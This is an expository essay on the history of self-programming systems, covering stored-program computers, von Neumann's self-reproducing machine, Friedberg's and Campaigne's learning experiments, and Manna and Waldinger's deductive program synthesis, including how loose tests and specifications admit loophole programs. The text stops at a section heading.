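# Self-Programming Systems and the Problem of Giving Them a Purpose

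## What a self-programming system is and where its purpose can come from

A self-programming system is a computer system that produces new programs, tests them, and uses the ones it accepts, sometimes as parts of itself. Researchers have built such systems since the 1950s, using random changes to machine code, logical proof, simulated evolution and, most recently, language models (neural networks trained on text and code). Nearly all of these systems have a generator that proposes candidate programs and an evaluator that determines which ones are good.

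Many early systems disappointed their builders. One explanation is that their generators were too weak to find good programs among the enormous number of possible ones. The other is that nobody could state what a good program was in a form a machine could use. Both may be true of the same system.

### Programs as data

Self-programming depends on modern computers storing instructions in the same memory as the numbers they work on. On ENIAC, the electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania built in the 1940s, operators set up each problem with cables, plugs and switches, so a calculation could not change its own program.

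In 1946, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann's *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* described a machine with a single memory for about 4,000 numbers, each 40 binary digits long. This memory can hold both instructions, which the paper calls "orders", and ordinary numbers if every order has a numerical code and the machine has some way to distinguish the two. A control unit carries out the order in place *n*, then the one in place *n* + 1, unless an order sends it elsewhere.

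Once an order is a number, the machine can calculate with it. Burks and colleagues gave the example of a program that looks up values in a table. The location of each value depends on an earlier result, so the program calculates the location and writes it into the order that fetches the value. They called this a partial substitution, since the rest of the order stays the same. The operation is simple, but a program that can overwrite part of an order can in principle write whole orders too.

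The engineers' reasons for the shared memory were mostly practical. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), trace the phrase "stored program" to an IBM team in 1949, and note that the 1945 report historians usually credit with the idea never uses the word "program". J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, liked the shared memory because it cut set-up time and meant designers no longer had to guess how much room programs and data would each need. His partner John Mauchly put more weight on letting one instruction modify another. He said in 1947 that this "transfers to the machine a burden which would otherwise fall upon the operator", meaning the work of writing out each variation of a repeated sequence by hand.

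The idea that a machine might produce programs is much older. Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976), in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, quote a note from July 1836 in which Charles Babbage wondered whether the punched cards that directed his calculating engine could make it punch more cards.

### Translation, self-modification and self-replication

Programs can act on programs in several ways, and people often confuse them with self-programming.

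Translation converts a program from the notation a person wrote it in to another. Compilers do this, and in the 1950s the process was usually called "automatic programming". Backus (1978), who led IBM's FORTRAN team, recalled that before 1954 programmers wrote almost everything in machine code or in assembly language, which adds little more than names to that code. Some automatic programming systems of the time let programmers use decimal numbers and symbolic names for memory locations. Most of the larger ones imitated a computer more convenient than the real one, usually with built-in arithmetic on fractions and very large numbers.

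Grace Hopper wrote A-0 in 1951 and 1952 for the UNIVAC I computer. Its input was a list of numeric codes, each standing for a ready-made subroutine and followed by the values that subroutine needed. A-0 turned the list into a machine-code program, which the operator then fed into the computer for a second run. Programmers today would more likely call it a linker or a loader (tools that join finished pieces of code and place them in memory) than a compiler. FORTRAN, which Backus's team developed between 1954 and 1957, went much further by accepting something close to algebraic formulas. But in both cases a person had already decided what the machine should compute and, for the most part, in what order.

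The meaning of "automatic programming" has kept changing. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a paper on whether it was feasible. He meant an assembler, which lets the programmer write a short code such as CLA and has the computer punch the right holes in the paper tape. A decade later the phrase meant FORTRAN. By the 2020s people were applying it to language models that write code from a description in ordinary English.

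David Parnas, a software engineer, concluded in 1985 that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. He was asking whether it could supply reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield. His argument concerned the specification, the statement of what a program must do rather than how it does it. If the specification already describes a procedure, Parnas argued, whoever writes it is writing a program. If it does not, the program that the computer derives from it is usually far too slow. He also argued that automatic programming would not help with missile defence because nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification.

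The remark seems right about compilers. It is less convincing about a system that receives only examples or a score, because nobody has written the program in any language.

Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, define self-programming as a process that takes a set of actions and a goal as input and outputs a program, composed of those actions, that should satisfy the goal. The designers supply the principles in advance, and the system works out the details from its own experience as it runs. The definition excludes automatic programming because, they argue, a program that must match its specification is in effect a compiled version of it. This argument does not hold in some cases. A specification can define the conditions an answer must meet and leave the machine to search for a way to meet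 them, and the machine then does compose a program from actions.

Self-modification means that a program changes its own instructions. This is not enough for self-programming. The table look-up of 1946 modified its own instructions, but the programmer had worked out beforehand exactly what kind of change would happen. Self-modification is also not necessary, because a system can write and test programs for other people to use without ever changing its own code.

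Thórisson and colleagues grade self-programming by how much of itself the system can change. At level one the system composes programs from a fixed stock of basic actions. At level two it also adds new basic actions. At level three it changes the principles by which it composes programs or adds actions, which may mean replacing programs that its designers gave it. They expect each further level to make a system more flexible, less stable and harder to analyse. They also point out that the series of levels stops somewhere, so some part of the system directs the changes without changing itself.

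A replicator is a program that copies itself, and a perfect one would produce the same program forever. Replication starts to resemble self-programming only when some copies differ from the original and some of the altered copies survive.

### Generating, testing and applying

A self-programming system generates a candidate program, tests it, applies it if it passes, and then repeats the loop. For example, a hypothetical system might have to find a program that doubles a number, which is a task small enough to check by hand.

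Take a machine with two storage places, A and B. A holds the number to be doubled and B starts at zero. The machine has three instructions, stored in memory as numbers:

- 1 copies the content of A into B.
- 2 adds the content of B to A.
- 3 adds one to A.

Suppose programs are two instructions long, which makes nine possible programs. The evaluator runs a single test on each program. It puts 2 in A, runs the program, and accepts it if A then holds 4.

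The generator writes a pair of numbers into memory, such as 1 1, and the machine runs them as instructions. This pair copies A into B twice, which leaves 2 in A, so the evaluator rejects it. The generator then writes another pair. It may reach 3 3 early. That program adds one twice, which turns 2 into 4, so the evaluator accepts it. But 3 3 doubles only the number 2. It is a loophole, a way to satisfy the evaluator without doing what the evaluator's author wanted.

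Two of the nine candidates, 3 3 and 1 2, pass this test. A second test, that an input of 3 must become 6, eliminates 3 3 and leaves 1 2, which doubles a number by copying it and adding the copy to the original.

The system can now store 1 2 as a new instruction, number 4, so that the program 4 4 multiplies by four. The same job takes four steps with the original three instructions, which gives 81 possible programs to search, but only two steps with the new one, which gives 16. Reusing accepted programs as instructions is attractive because it shrinks later searches, but it can also spread errors. If the system had stored 3 3 by mistake, every later program that used it would have contained the error.

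The two explanations of failure correspond to the two halves of this loop, search and evaluation. The search gets harder very fast as programs get longer. With three instructions, there are 59,049 programs of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Evaluation is unusually easy on the toy machine because its instructions can only turn a number *n* into *an* + *b*. Two points determine a straight line, so the two tests are enough to show whether a program of any length is correct. Most programming languages lack this property. Once an instruction can branch on a value, a program can give correct answers for the numbers in the tests and wrong answers for all the others.

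Real systems also differ in when they evaluate a candidate. Some run it and measure what it did, as here, while others evaluate it before it runs, using its definition or past record. Thórisson and colleagues warn that the ability to program itself is not enough to make a system better than an ordinary program. Without good principles to guide the process, the system has more ways to go wrong.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

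The mathematician John von Neumann came to self-replication through a puzzle about complexity. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and some lines have become more complex over long periods of evolution. Yet a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product, plus the equipment to read and follow it. That would make the builder more complicated than the product, and each generation simpler than the last.

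Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the text of a lecture he gave in 1948, contains his answer. He imagined a reservoir in which elementary parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers, and a machine in it that consists of three units:

- A builder, A, receives the description of any machine and constructs that machine from the floating parts.
- A copier, B, receives a description and makes a second one exactly like it, without acting on what it describes.
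- A controller, C, first has A build the machine in the description, then has B copy the description, then inserts the copy into the new machine and sets it loose.

The three units together make up D. Von Neumann used $I_D$ for a description of D, and E for D with that description inserted into it. When E runs, the builder reads $I_D$ and makes a new D, the copier makes a new $I_D$, and the controller puts the new $I_D$ inside the new D, which produces a second E.

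The machine uses the description in two ways. The builder interprets it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on without end. $I_D$ describes only D, which is complete before anyone writes $I_D$. The stored-program computer relies on the same double role, since it can execute a string of numbers as instructions or copy it as data.

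E has no task beyond reproduction, but von Neumann's design allows for one. If we replace $I_D$ with a description of D plus some other machine F, the new machine reproduces itself and also builds F. A random change in the F part of the description does not stop the reproduction, but the descendants build something else instead of F. F is what was later called a payload in computer viruses, meaning whatever a replicator does besides copying itself. The design works equally well for any F and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

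Von Neumann was interested in more than reproduction. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first self-reproducing machines, presents reproduction as the way he hoped to get machines whose descendants could take on harder and harder problems. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* likewise stresses that his scheme is more complicated than copying requires because he wanted the logic that evolution needs. But when he died in 1957, he had worked out only one design in detail, on a grid of cells. A single machine with its description would have filled about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

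Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor in von Neumann's group at Princeton, had replicators running by 1953. They were far cruder, just integers on a strip of memory that copied themselves according to fixed rules, and at first the only test was whether a pattern of them persisted. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he then wondered whether he could select patterns for a task of his choosing. In 1959 and 1960 he had rival patterns compete for a memory location by playing a simple game, with part of each pattern read as its strategy. The play improved in several runs, but results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and stopped its host from improving further. The game was Barricelli's idea, and he had to build it into the rules of the patterns' world from outside.

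### Where a purpose can sit

In the same 1948 lecture, von Neumann discussed a theorem of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells. As he read it, such a network can carry out any behaviour that a person can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The difficulty then lies in describing the behaviour. Von Neumann thought it easy enough to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides, but the description gets longer and vaguer as it is extended to triangles with curved sides, gaps in the sides, or sides marked only by shading. He suspected that the shortest description of visual resemblance in general might be the wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain. If so, it would be futile to ask for a concise statement of the goal before building the machine.

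McCulloch, who was in the audience, said he envied von Neumann most for having, from the beginning, a blueprint of what his machines were supposed to do.

The builders of self-programming systems have had to put something in place of that blueprint. Thórisson and colleagues sort the possibilities by their form: a goal can be a state to reach, a value to make as large as possible, a statement to make true, or a function to approximate. Sorted instead by where the system finds its purpose, the main possibilities are these:

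- A right-or-wrong signal: something outside the program marks each result as good or bad, as in Friedberg's learning machine of 1958.
- A formal specification: someone writes down in logic what must hold of the program's result.
- An internal score: the system keeps a number for each of its own rules or programs and favours the high ones.
- A test suite: someone supplies a collection of inputs together with the outputs that a correct program gives.
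- Survival: programs that go on existing and copying themselves count as good, as in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs from the 1990s.
- A human's instruction: someone says in ordinary language what the program should do.

A single system can draw its purpose from several of these sources. The doubling machine used a test suite that had one test at first and later two. The tests came from a plain English instruction that the machine never received.

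## Friedberg's learning machine, 1958–1959: a program graded right or wrong

The doubling machine in the previous section keeps no record of the programs it rejects. In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, tested a system that recorded how well its instructions had performed. He hoped the record would guide it towards programs that worked. The system's purpose came entirely from a right-or-wrong signal, and the tasks were so small and exact that a vague goal could not explain a failure.

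### Herman, the Teacher and the Learner

Friedberg ran the experiment on an IBM 704 at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie. He explained his motive in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*. He argued that anyone who wants a machine to translate languages or direct an organisation must either reduce the activity to a science so exact that we can give the machine complete instructions, or develop a machine that can do things "without being told precisely how".

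The 704 simulated three components. Herman was a very simple computer with a program of 64 instructions, each in a numbered location. The Teacher set Herman's inputs and checked its outputs. The Learner changed Herman's instructions without any description of the task, using only the Teacher's signal of whether each run was right or wrong.

In the first part of *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg proposed to try many programs and to choose, for each location, the instruction most often associated with a successful result. One learning cycle went roughly like this:

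1. The Teacher puts the inputs into Herman's memory.
2. Herman runs its current program, which starts out random.
3. The Teacher checks the output and reports success or failure.
4. The Learner adjusts the record of the individual instructions in the program, so that a success makes them more likely to appear again.
5. The Learner changes the program, and the cycle repeats.

The Learner assigned credit to an instruction in a particular location. It therefore searched for a good instruction for each location more or less independently, and the program was the combination of these choices.

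### What a right answer is worth

One of the problems was to compute the AND of two binary digits and put the result in an assigned location. The AND of two digits is 1 if both are 1, and otherwise 0. A specification could hardly be clearer, since it has only four cases. But a program can be right in most of them without computing anything:

| First digit | Second digit | Correct answer | Program that always writes 0 | Program that copies the first digit |
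|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both of these useless programs are right in three cases out of four, so if the inputs are random, their instructions gain credit on three quarters of the runs. A program that computes the AND correctly and then inverts the answer with one superfluous instruction is wrong in all four cases. Removing that instruction would fix the program, but its instructions gain no credit.

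The Teacher can still avoid accepting a bad program by requiring a long run of right answers. A program that is right three quarters of the time has about one chance in 300 of getting 20 in a row right, and about three chances in ten trillion of getting 100. However, this requirement doesn't correct the misleading credit that the Learner has collected along the way.

Friedberg described his preliminary results as a limited success. Howard Campaigne wrote in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning* (1959) that the machine had made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial, on "one of the simplest tasks he could imagine". Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, agreed in a 1961 review that the machine had learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but said it took about a thousand times as long as one would expect from pure chance.

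If Campaigne and Minsky had the same task in mind, blind guessing would have solved it in a few hundred attempts. The machine's record of past successes was meant to shorten the search, but the search seems to have been much longer with it.

### Crediting single instructions

Minsky thought the Learner went wrong by giving credit to individual instructions, and he expected little from that approach. A program works because groups of instructions work together, and these groups are often parts of larger ones. He thought credit for a success could go only to such groups, for example to subroutines.

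The toy machine from the previous section is small enough to show the problem. Its instruction 1 copies A into B, instruction 2 adds B to A, and instruction 3 adds one to A. If the only test is whether a program turns 2 into 4, two programs pass: instruction 1 followed by instruction 2, and instruction 3 run twice. Suppose a learner tries all nine programs once and gives each instruction in a successful program one point for the location it occupied. Instructions 1 and 3 then have one point each in the first location, and instructions 2 and 3 have one point each in the second.

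The learner then picks a top-scoring instruction for each location. It may pick instruction 1 followed by instruction 3, which turns the number 2 into 3. It may instead pick instruction 3 followed by instruction 2, which gives the same result because B is still empty when the machine adds it. Two of the four possible combinations fail, although they contain only top-scoring instructions. Copying A into B is useful only if a later instruction uses B, and a score for the copying instruction alone can't record this.

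A second difficulty remains even if the credit is fair. With both tests in force (2 must become 4, and 3 must become 6), only the program 1 2 passes. Four other programs, 1 1, 1 3, 2 2 and 3 2, have one wrong instruction, and the remaining four have two. All eight get the same mark, so a learner that changes one instruction at a time cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

Minsky called this the "mesa" phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills with steep sides. A search that proceeds by small changes needs to see which ones improve the score, but when the only grades are right and wrong, many small changes leave the score the same. He quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who had run into the same problem with chess and doubted that "win, lose, or draw" for a whole game contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in a reasonable time. Newell proposed dividing the game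 into goals and subgoals, each of which could succeed or fail separately.

One way to assign credit is to share it equally, so that each decision in a task with a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky accepted that this works in machines whose parts contribute nearly independently, but added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

### The arithmetic of blind search

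Campaigne's paper, in the *Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference* (1959), is mostly about ways to shorten the search. It also contains the numbers needed to calculate how much computation blind search takes.

His random programs had four kinds of instruction: load a number, store it, complement it (swap its zeros and ones), or jump to another line if it is positive. In a typical experiment the program had 16 lines, and each instruction referred to one of 16 places. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 possible instructions per line, and the number of possible programs is

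$$64^{16} = 2^{96} \approx 8 \times 10^{28}.$$

With the same 64 choices for each of Herman's 64 locations, the number of programs would have 116 digits.

These totals show why Friedberg wanted to judge instructions separately. Campaigne's 16 lines allow only 16 × 64 = 1,024 pairings of an instruction with a line. If each pairing were good or bad regardless of the others, a machine could try them all in minutes.

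The length of a blind search depends on the proportion of programs that work, so a large total doesn't by itself make the search long. Many different programs do the same job, especially when most of their lines have no effect on the result. Campaigne estimated from his results that around $2^{84}$ of the $2^{96}$ programs passed his test, or one in 4,096. If a fraction $p$ of all programs works and each attempt is an independent random draw, a search takes $1/p$ attempts on average, here 4,096. Half of all searches end within about 2,800 attempts.

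The picture changes when a program has to do two things. Suppose a fraction $p_1$ of programs does the first task and a fraction $p_2$ does the second, and that doing one makes a program neither more nor less likely to do the other. Then only $p_1 p_2$ of them do both, and a search that rewards nothing short of complete success takes on average

$$\frac{1}{p_1 p_2} = \frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2}$$

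attempts. Two tasks of 4,096 attempts each become one task of almost 17 million. If the machine could instead find a program for each task separately and keep both, the costs would add, to 8,192.

Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors in learning a single task, so by the same reasoning a double task would take it several hundred thousand times as long. Campaigne guessed that this might come to a million computer hours, or 114 years on one machine running continuously. The calculation is rough, because real tasks are seldom independent and a program for one may contain half of what the other needs. But a learner that receives only one mark for the whole result has no way to keep that half.

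### Campaigne's attempts to shorten the search

Campaigne, who worked at American University in Washington, tried to make the task as easy as possible. In most of his experiments the program only had to move a word (one memory cell's worth of data) from one place to another. He restricted the random instructions to an approved list and kept the program apart from its data, because otherwise the computer would halt when it tried to execute data. Random programs very often loop forever, so he also stopped any run that took too long and counted it as a failure.

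He noted that with enough such restrictions, the result becomes a foregone conclusion, and the experimenter has in effect written the program.

The main comparison concerned what to change after a failure:

- Rewriting the whole program at random led to success after about 2,500 errors.
- Rewriting one instruction, taking the lines in turn, needed about 6,000 trials.
- Rewriting one instruction chosen by "success numbers" needed more than 100,000.

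Each instruction had a success number that went up after a success and down after a failure. Campaigne described the method as roughly Friedberg's, though less elaborate. It was the only one of the three methods that used experience from earlier runs, and it was by far the slowest.

The gap between the first two methods may be smaller than it looks, because Campaigne counted errors for one and trials for the other. In one set of experiments, about 38 per cent of the trials looked like successes by accident. At that rate, 6,000 trials would contain about 3,700 errors. No similar adjustment makes the success numbers look better.

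The accidental successes may help explain why the scoring did so badly. An instruction that prevents the program from ever working can still be present when the output happens to be right, and it then gains credit and becomes harder to replace. Rewriting the whole program avoids this problem because a bad instruction rarely survives into the next attempt. Campaigne's own explanation, close to the one Minsky gave later, was that a line of code is "not itself a unit", so a score for it means little.

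When Campaigne let each program run for 14 steps instead of 7, the median number of trials fell only from 6,800 to 4,400. He suspected that the programs undid their earlier progress during the extra steps. Putting the word to be copied in two accessible places instead of one helped more, cutting the median from 5,800 to 2,600.

He also ran 40 experiments with programs of just two instructions. The shortest took 20 trials and the longest 3,198. Campaigne described the learning as abrupt, "a flash of insight". That is generous, because we would also expect widely varying trial counts and sudden success from random guessing, and nothing in these runs suggests that a failed trial brought the machine any closer to success.

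A right-or-wrong mark also gives no reason to continue the search once a program passes. Campaigne tried to solve this with "twins", two programs that competed to learn the same task. As soon as one succeeded, the other had to do the task faster. This produced some improvement, but no sooner than setting a high standard from the start did.

Friedberg instead placed his hopes in building each new program from lines of two successful ones, much as offspring take genes from both parents. He thought the number of trials needed to meet several requirements might then be the sum of the trials needed for each, rather than the product. John Koza's genetic programming later combined programs in a similar way.

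### Part II and Minsky's objection

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine by changing how it generated programs and how it used the scores. They also tried "priming", starting Herman off with some useful instructions already in place. The machine got much faster but, by Minsky's account, still did a little worse than chance.

To test whether the scores helped, Friedberg and colleagues ran comparison machines without them. The machines with scores generally did better. The researchers took this as a sign that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn and could be a basis for building learning machines.

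Minsky disagreed. Friedberg and colleagues had concluded that the original machine failed because it changed only one instruction at a time and got stuck where such small changes didn't affect its performance. In Minsky's view, all their improvements only made the changes larger. Larger changes make the search more random, and a more random search does about as well as chance. He wanted to see at least one result better than chance before he would discuss whether the learning mechanism worked.

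The two sides were making different comparisons, and they can both be right. Scores may help a machine that changes one instruction at a time, while that way of searching is still worse than drawing a whole new program at random each time. Friedberg began by asking whether the machine could avoid going through an astronomical number of possibilities. Minsky's comparison seems the right one for that question, because a method that does worse than random guessing doesn't avoid that search.

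Campaigne's figures support Minsky on the step size, since complete rewriting was the quickest of Campaigne's three methods. But his machine did far worse with success numbers than without them, the opposite of what the comparison runs in Part II found. His programs were a quarter as long as Herman's, his instructions were different and his scoring was simpler, so scoring may have helped Herman and hurt Campaigne's machine. Part II therefore showed, at most, that scores could help in one particular design.

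In Part II, Friedberg and colleagues treated debugging, the correction of a faulty program, as a special case of search. Their clearest success came from splitting a problem into parts and dealing with the parts in order of difficulty. This is expected because, when each part is graded separately, the numbers of trials needed for the parts are added instead of multiplied. Minsky called the success real and pointed out that the demonstration used no scoring of instructions.

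### An exact goal was not enough

"I am not satisfied by the way it came about", Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson about the machine's success. The article's headline credited the computer with an ability to learn, but Friedberg said he was as far from the ultimate goals of the research as someone who notices that paper sticks to a comb is from inventing radio. Minsky praised the introduction to the 1958 paper as a thoughtful discussion of whether the scheme was plausible. He was surprised that the 1959 paper did not recognise that the early doubts had probably been justified.

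This case rules out one of the two explanations of failure, an unclear purpose. The Teacher could check every answer, and a program that passed enough checks did what Friedberg wanted. The machine still did worse than chance, so a clear purpose is not enough for a self-programming system to succeed.

I would not put all of the blame on the generator, however, because the same goal can be given to a system in more or less helpful forms. "Compute the AND of two digits" describes the task completely, but the Learner received only a success or a failure after each run. A signal that distinguished a nearly correct program from a hopeless one would have conveyed the same goal and given the search a direction. But whoever designs such a signal must know something about what partial success looks like.

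Minsky wanted that knowledge to come from a graded sequence of problems. The machine must be able to solve the first problem with the abilities it starts with, and each later one with reasonably simple combinations of methods it has already found. Without such a sequence, he thought, the designer would have to build in advanced abilities or accept a search on the scale of biological evolution.

This moves part of the work back to a person. Whoever chooses the sequence has to see in advance which small problems lead to the large one, and that takes much of the knowledge needed to write the program. Campaigne had the same worry about success numbers. He wrote that they might work if someone first organised the program into suitable units, but that it would then begin to look as if the experimenters had built the answer into their approach.

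## Programs derived from a written specification, 1962–1988

Friedberg's Learner received only a mark after each run, never a description of its task. Other researchers took the opposite approach, in which a person writes out in full what the program must achieve and the machine derives a program from that statement. The logician Alonzo Church posed an early version of this problem in the summer of 1957, while Friedberg was running his experiment. Church asked for a method that turns mathematical requirements into a circuit that meets them.

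If the derivation is sound, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, not only for the inputs someone tested. But a person has to write the specification and the machine has to find the derivation, and both turned out to be hard.

### Programming as the removal of differences

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought a machine could write programs the way people solve other problems. He presented his Heuristic Compiler at a conference in 1962 and then in *Experiments with a Heuristic Compiler* (1963). The compiler compares the present state with the desired one, looks for an operation that removes a difference between them, and repeats. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing success.

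Jensen (1966), in *The Evolution of Compilers*, a survey for IBM staff, described three routines that make up the compiler:

- The first takes a description of the relevant memory cells before and after the wanted program has run, and produces a program that turns one state into the other. The description mentions only what changes.
- The second takes a command in the form of an encoded sentence. It searches its stock of finished routines for the one whose description is most similar, then looks for operators that remove the remaining differences.
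- The third, the General Compiler, accepts either kind of information and calls on the other two.

A list of differences gives the search a direction, which Friedberg's right-or-wrong mark did not, but that direction can be wrong. Suppose one cell holds 5, another holds 8, and the program must swap them. Copying the 8 into the first cell removes one difference, but it also destroys the only 5 in memory, so nothing can remove the other difference. A correct program starts by saving the 5 in a third cell, even though that step removes neither difference.

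Jensen pointed out that many programs can match the same description of the states before and after a program runs, some more efficiently or elegantly than others. The compiler searches for one of these programs.

Her survey also listed a vague goal as one mark of the "ill-structured" problems that heuristic methods were supposed to handle. The compiler could not accept a vague goal, so someone had to decide which cells mattered and what each had to contain. It mostly did what Jensen called coding, which she distinguished from the harder task of programming, which may include choosing how to represent the problem.

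### Reading a program off a proof

Richard Waldinger, one of Simon's doctoral students, used logical proof instead of a list of differences. In 1969, he and Richard Lee published a program-writing system based on an automatic theorem prover, and Cordell Green published a similar one. Waldinger later developed a fuller version with Zohar Manna of Stanford University.

Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, which appeared in a journal in 1980, give the whole-number square root as an example of a specification. For a number $n$, it asks for a whole number $z$ such that

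$$z^2 \le n < (z+1)^2,$$

provided that $n$ is a whole number and not negative. For $n = 10$ the answer is 3, because 9 is at most 10 and 16 is more than 10. Nothing in the formula explains how to find the 3.

Every specification in their system has two parts. The input condition $P(a)$ describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the output condition $R(a, z)$ describes how the output $z$ must relate to the input $a$. To derive a program, the machine tries to prove that

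$$\text{for every } a, \text{ if } P(a), \text{ then there is some } z \text{ such that } R(a, z).$$

The proof must be constructive, meaning it must provide a way to find $z$. Some proofs show that something exists without providing a way to find it. For example, in a town of 400 people, at least two must share a birthday because there are only 366 possible dates, but this argument doesn't show which two. A constructive proof would give a procedure for finding them, and that procedure is the program.

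### The larger of two numbers

Manna and Waldinger keep the proof in a table. Each goal has an output beside it, the piece of program that gives a right answer if the goal is true. When the machine changes a goal, it makes the matching change to the output. The derivation ends when a goal has become "true" and the output beside it contains only operations that the programming language provides.

Take a program that returns the larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$. Its output $z$ must be at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them:

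| Step | Goal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the specification | $z \ge a$ and $z \ge b$ and ($z = a$ or $z = b$) | $z$ |
| 2. Try $a$ for $z$ in step 1 | $a \ge b$ | $a$ |
| 3. Try $b$ for $z$ in step 1 | $b \ge a$ | $b$ |
| 4. Rewrite step 3 | not ($a \ge b$) | $b$ |
| 5. Combine steps 2 and 4 | true | if $a \ge b$ then $a$, else $b$ |

Step 2 leaves only $a \ge b$ to prove, because $a \ge a$ and $a = a$ are always true. Step 3 works the same way. Step 4 uses the fact that, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so if $a \ge b$ is false, $b \ge a$ must be true. Steps 2 and 4 together cover all cases, since $a \ge b$ is either true or false, and the machine joins their outputs with a test. The "if" in the program comes from the division into cases in the proof.

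All three parts of the specification matter. If the author forgets to require that $z$ equal $a$ or $b$, a program that returns $a^2 + b^2$ can also be proved correct for whole numbers, even though it returns 13 as the larger of 2 and 3.

### How a proof produces a loop

Most useful programs repeat steps, and in a derived program the repetition comes from mathematical induction. To prove something about a number, one may assume that it holds for all smaller numbers. The program may therefore call itself, as long as the input gets smaller each time.

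Manna and Waldinger work through whole-number division in full. The program receives a nonnegative $i$ and a positive $j$, and must find a $y$ such that $i = y \cdot j + z$ for some remainder $z$ with $0 \le z < j$.

The machine first tries $y = 0$. The equation becomes $i = z$, so 0 is the right output whenever $i < j$. It then tries a $y$ that is one more than some other number $y_1$. The equation becomes $i - j = y_1 \cdot j + z$, which is the original problem with $i - j$ in place of $i$. Since $j$ is positive, $i - j$ is smaller than $i$, and the proof may assume that the program already handles it. The output in this case is the answer for $i - j$, plus one. It holds whenever $j \le i$, because otherwise $i - j$ would be negative. Together the two cases give

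$$\text{div}(i, j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i < j \\ \text{div}(i - j,\ j) + 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To divide 7 by 3, the program subtracts 3 twice, reaches 1, and returns 2. The same proof yields a program for the remainder if the machine keeps track of $z$ instead of $y$.

The specification never mentions repeated subtraction, so this program is more than a compiled version of it.

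### Finding the proof

According to Manna and Waldinger, induction was the main obstacle for the systems of 1969. Green's system and Waldinger and Lee's used resolution, a rule for combining two logical statements into a third. Induction was difficult to express in that form, so the systems had trouble with loops. Later theorem provers handled induction but could no longer prove that an output exists, which made them useless for writing programs. Other researchers gave up theorem proving and rewrote the specification step by step until it became a program. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes DEDALUS, a running system of this kind.

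Their later approach combined resolution, induction and rewriting, but they wrote that "no implementation exists" and set aside the question of how the machine should choose its next step. The later *Introduction to Deductive Synthesis* still reported no implementation.

The method is harder than the example of the larger number makes it look, because there a person chose $a$ and $b$ as the values to try. A machine has many other possible steps, nearly all of them useless. Manna and Waldinger give an example with one goal and one known fact, each made of two parts, which resolution can combine in four ways. Three of the four lead to the goal "false", which is no help because it cannot be proved. The method never has to delete a statement, so the number of statements keeps growing. Twenty statements form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

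They had ways to reduce the waste. One filter excludes the three bad combinations in the example. A rewriting rule may turn $x + 0$ into $x$, but never $x$ into $x + 0$, which the machine could otherwise repeat forever. The system adds an induction assumption only when a new goal repeats the pattern of an earlier one, as happened with $i - j$, because too many assumptions would make the proof hard to find. These rules remove bad steps, but the machine still has to search the remaining steps for good ones.

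SRI, Waldinger's employer, wrote in its research proposal *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems* that the performance of earlier systems had been disappointing because their methods of proof were too weak and because users had to state their problems in "an unnatural language".

### The sorting specification that accepts an empty list

Sorting is a standard example because everyone knows what it means. The obvious specification, that the output must be in order, is met by the empty list, which has no items that could be out of place. A theorem prover can therefore substitute the empty list for $z$, prove the goal, and stop. The resulting program ignores its input and always returns the empty list, and the proof that it meets the specification is valid.

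In the doubling machine of the first section, a bad program passed because there was only one test, and more tests would have exposed it. But testing against the statement "the output is in order" can't expose the empty list as a wrong answer, because an empty list is in order. A better theorem prover doesn't help either, and may only find the empty list sooner.

If the author adds to the specification that every item in the output must come from the input, the empty list still passes. If the author also requires every item of the input to appear in the output, the empty list fails, but a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 passes because both values are present. Manna and Waldinger therefore require the output to be ordered and to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times.

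*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a bachelor's thesis by Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), describes how Isabella Dramnesc expressed the same condition with multisets, collections where repeated items count separately. The main proof in her derivation of a sorting program needs an auxiliary routine, such as one that inserts an item into a sorted list, so the system starts a second derivation to produce it.

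Even the full specification allows bad programs. A program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one meets it, but ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements and twenty have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The specification sets no limit on running time, and Parnas's complaint that programs derived from specifications are usually far too slow concerns this omission. The specification also allows any order among tied items, such as customers of the same age in a list sorted by age, although its author may have wanted them to keep their original order.

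### When the specification is as long as the program

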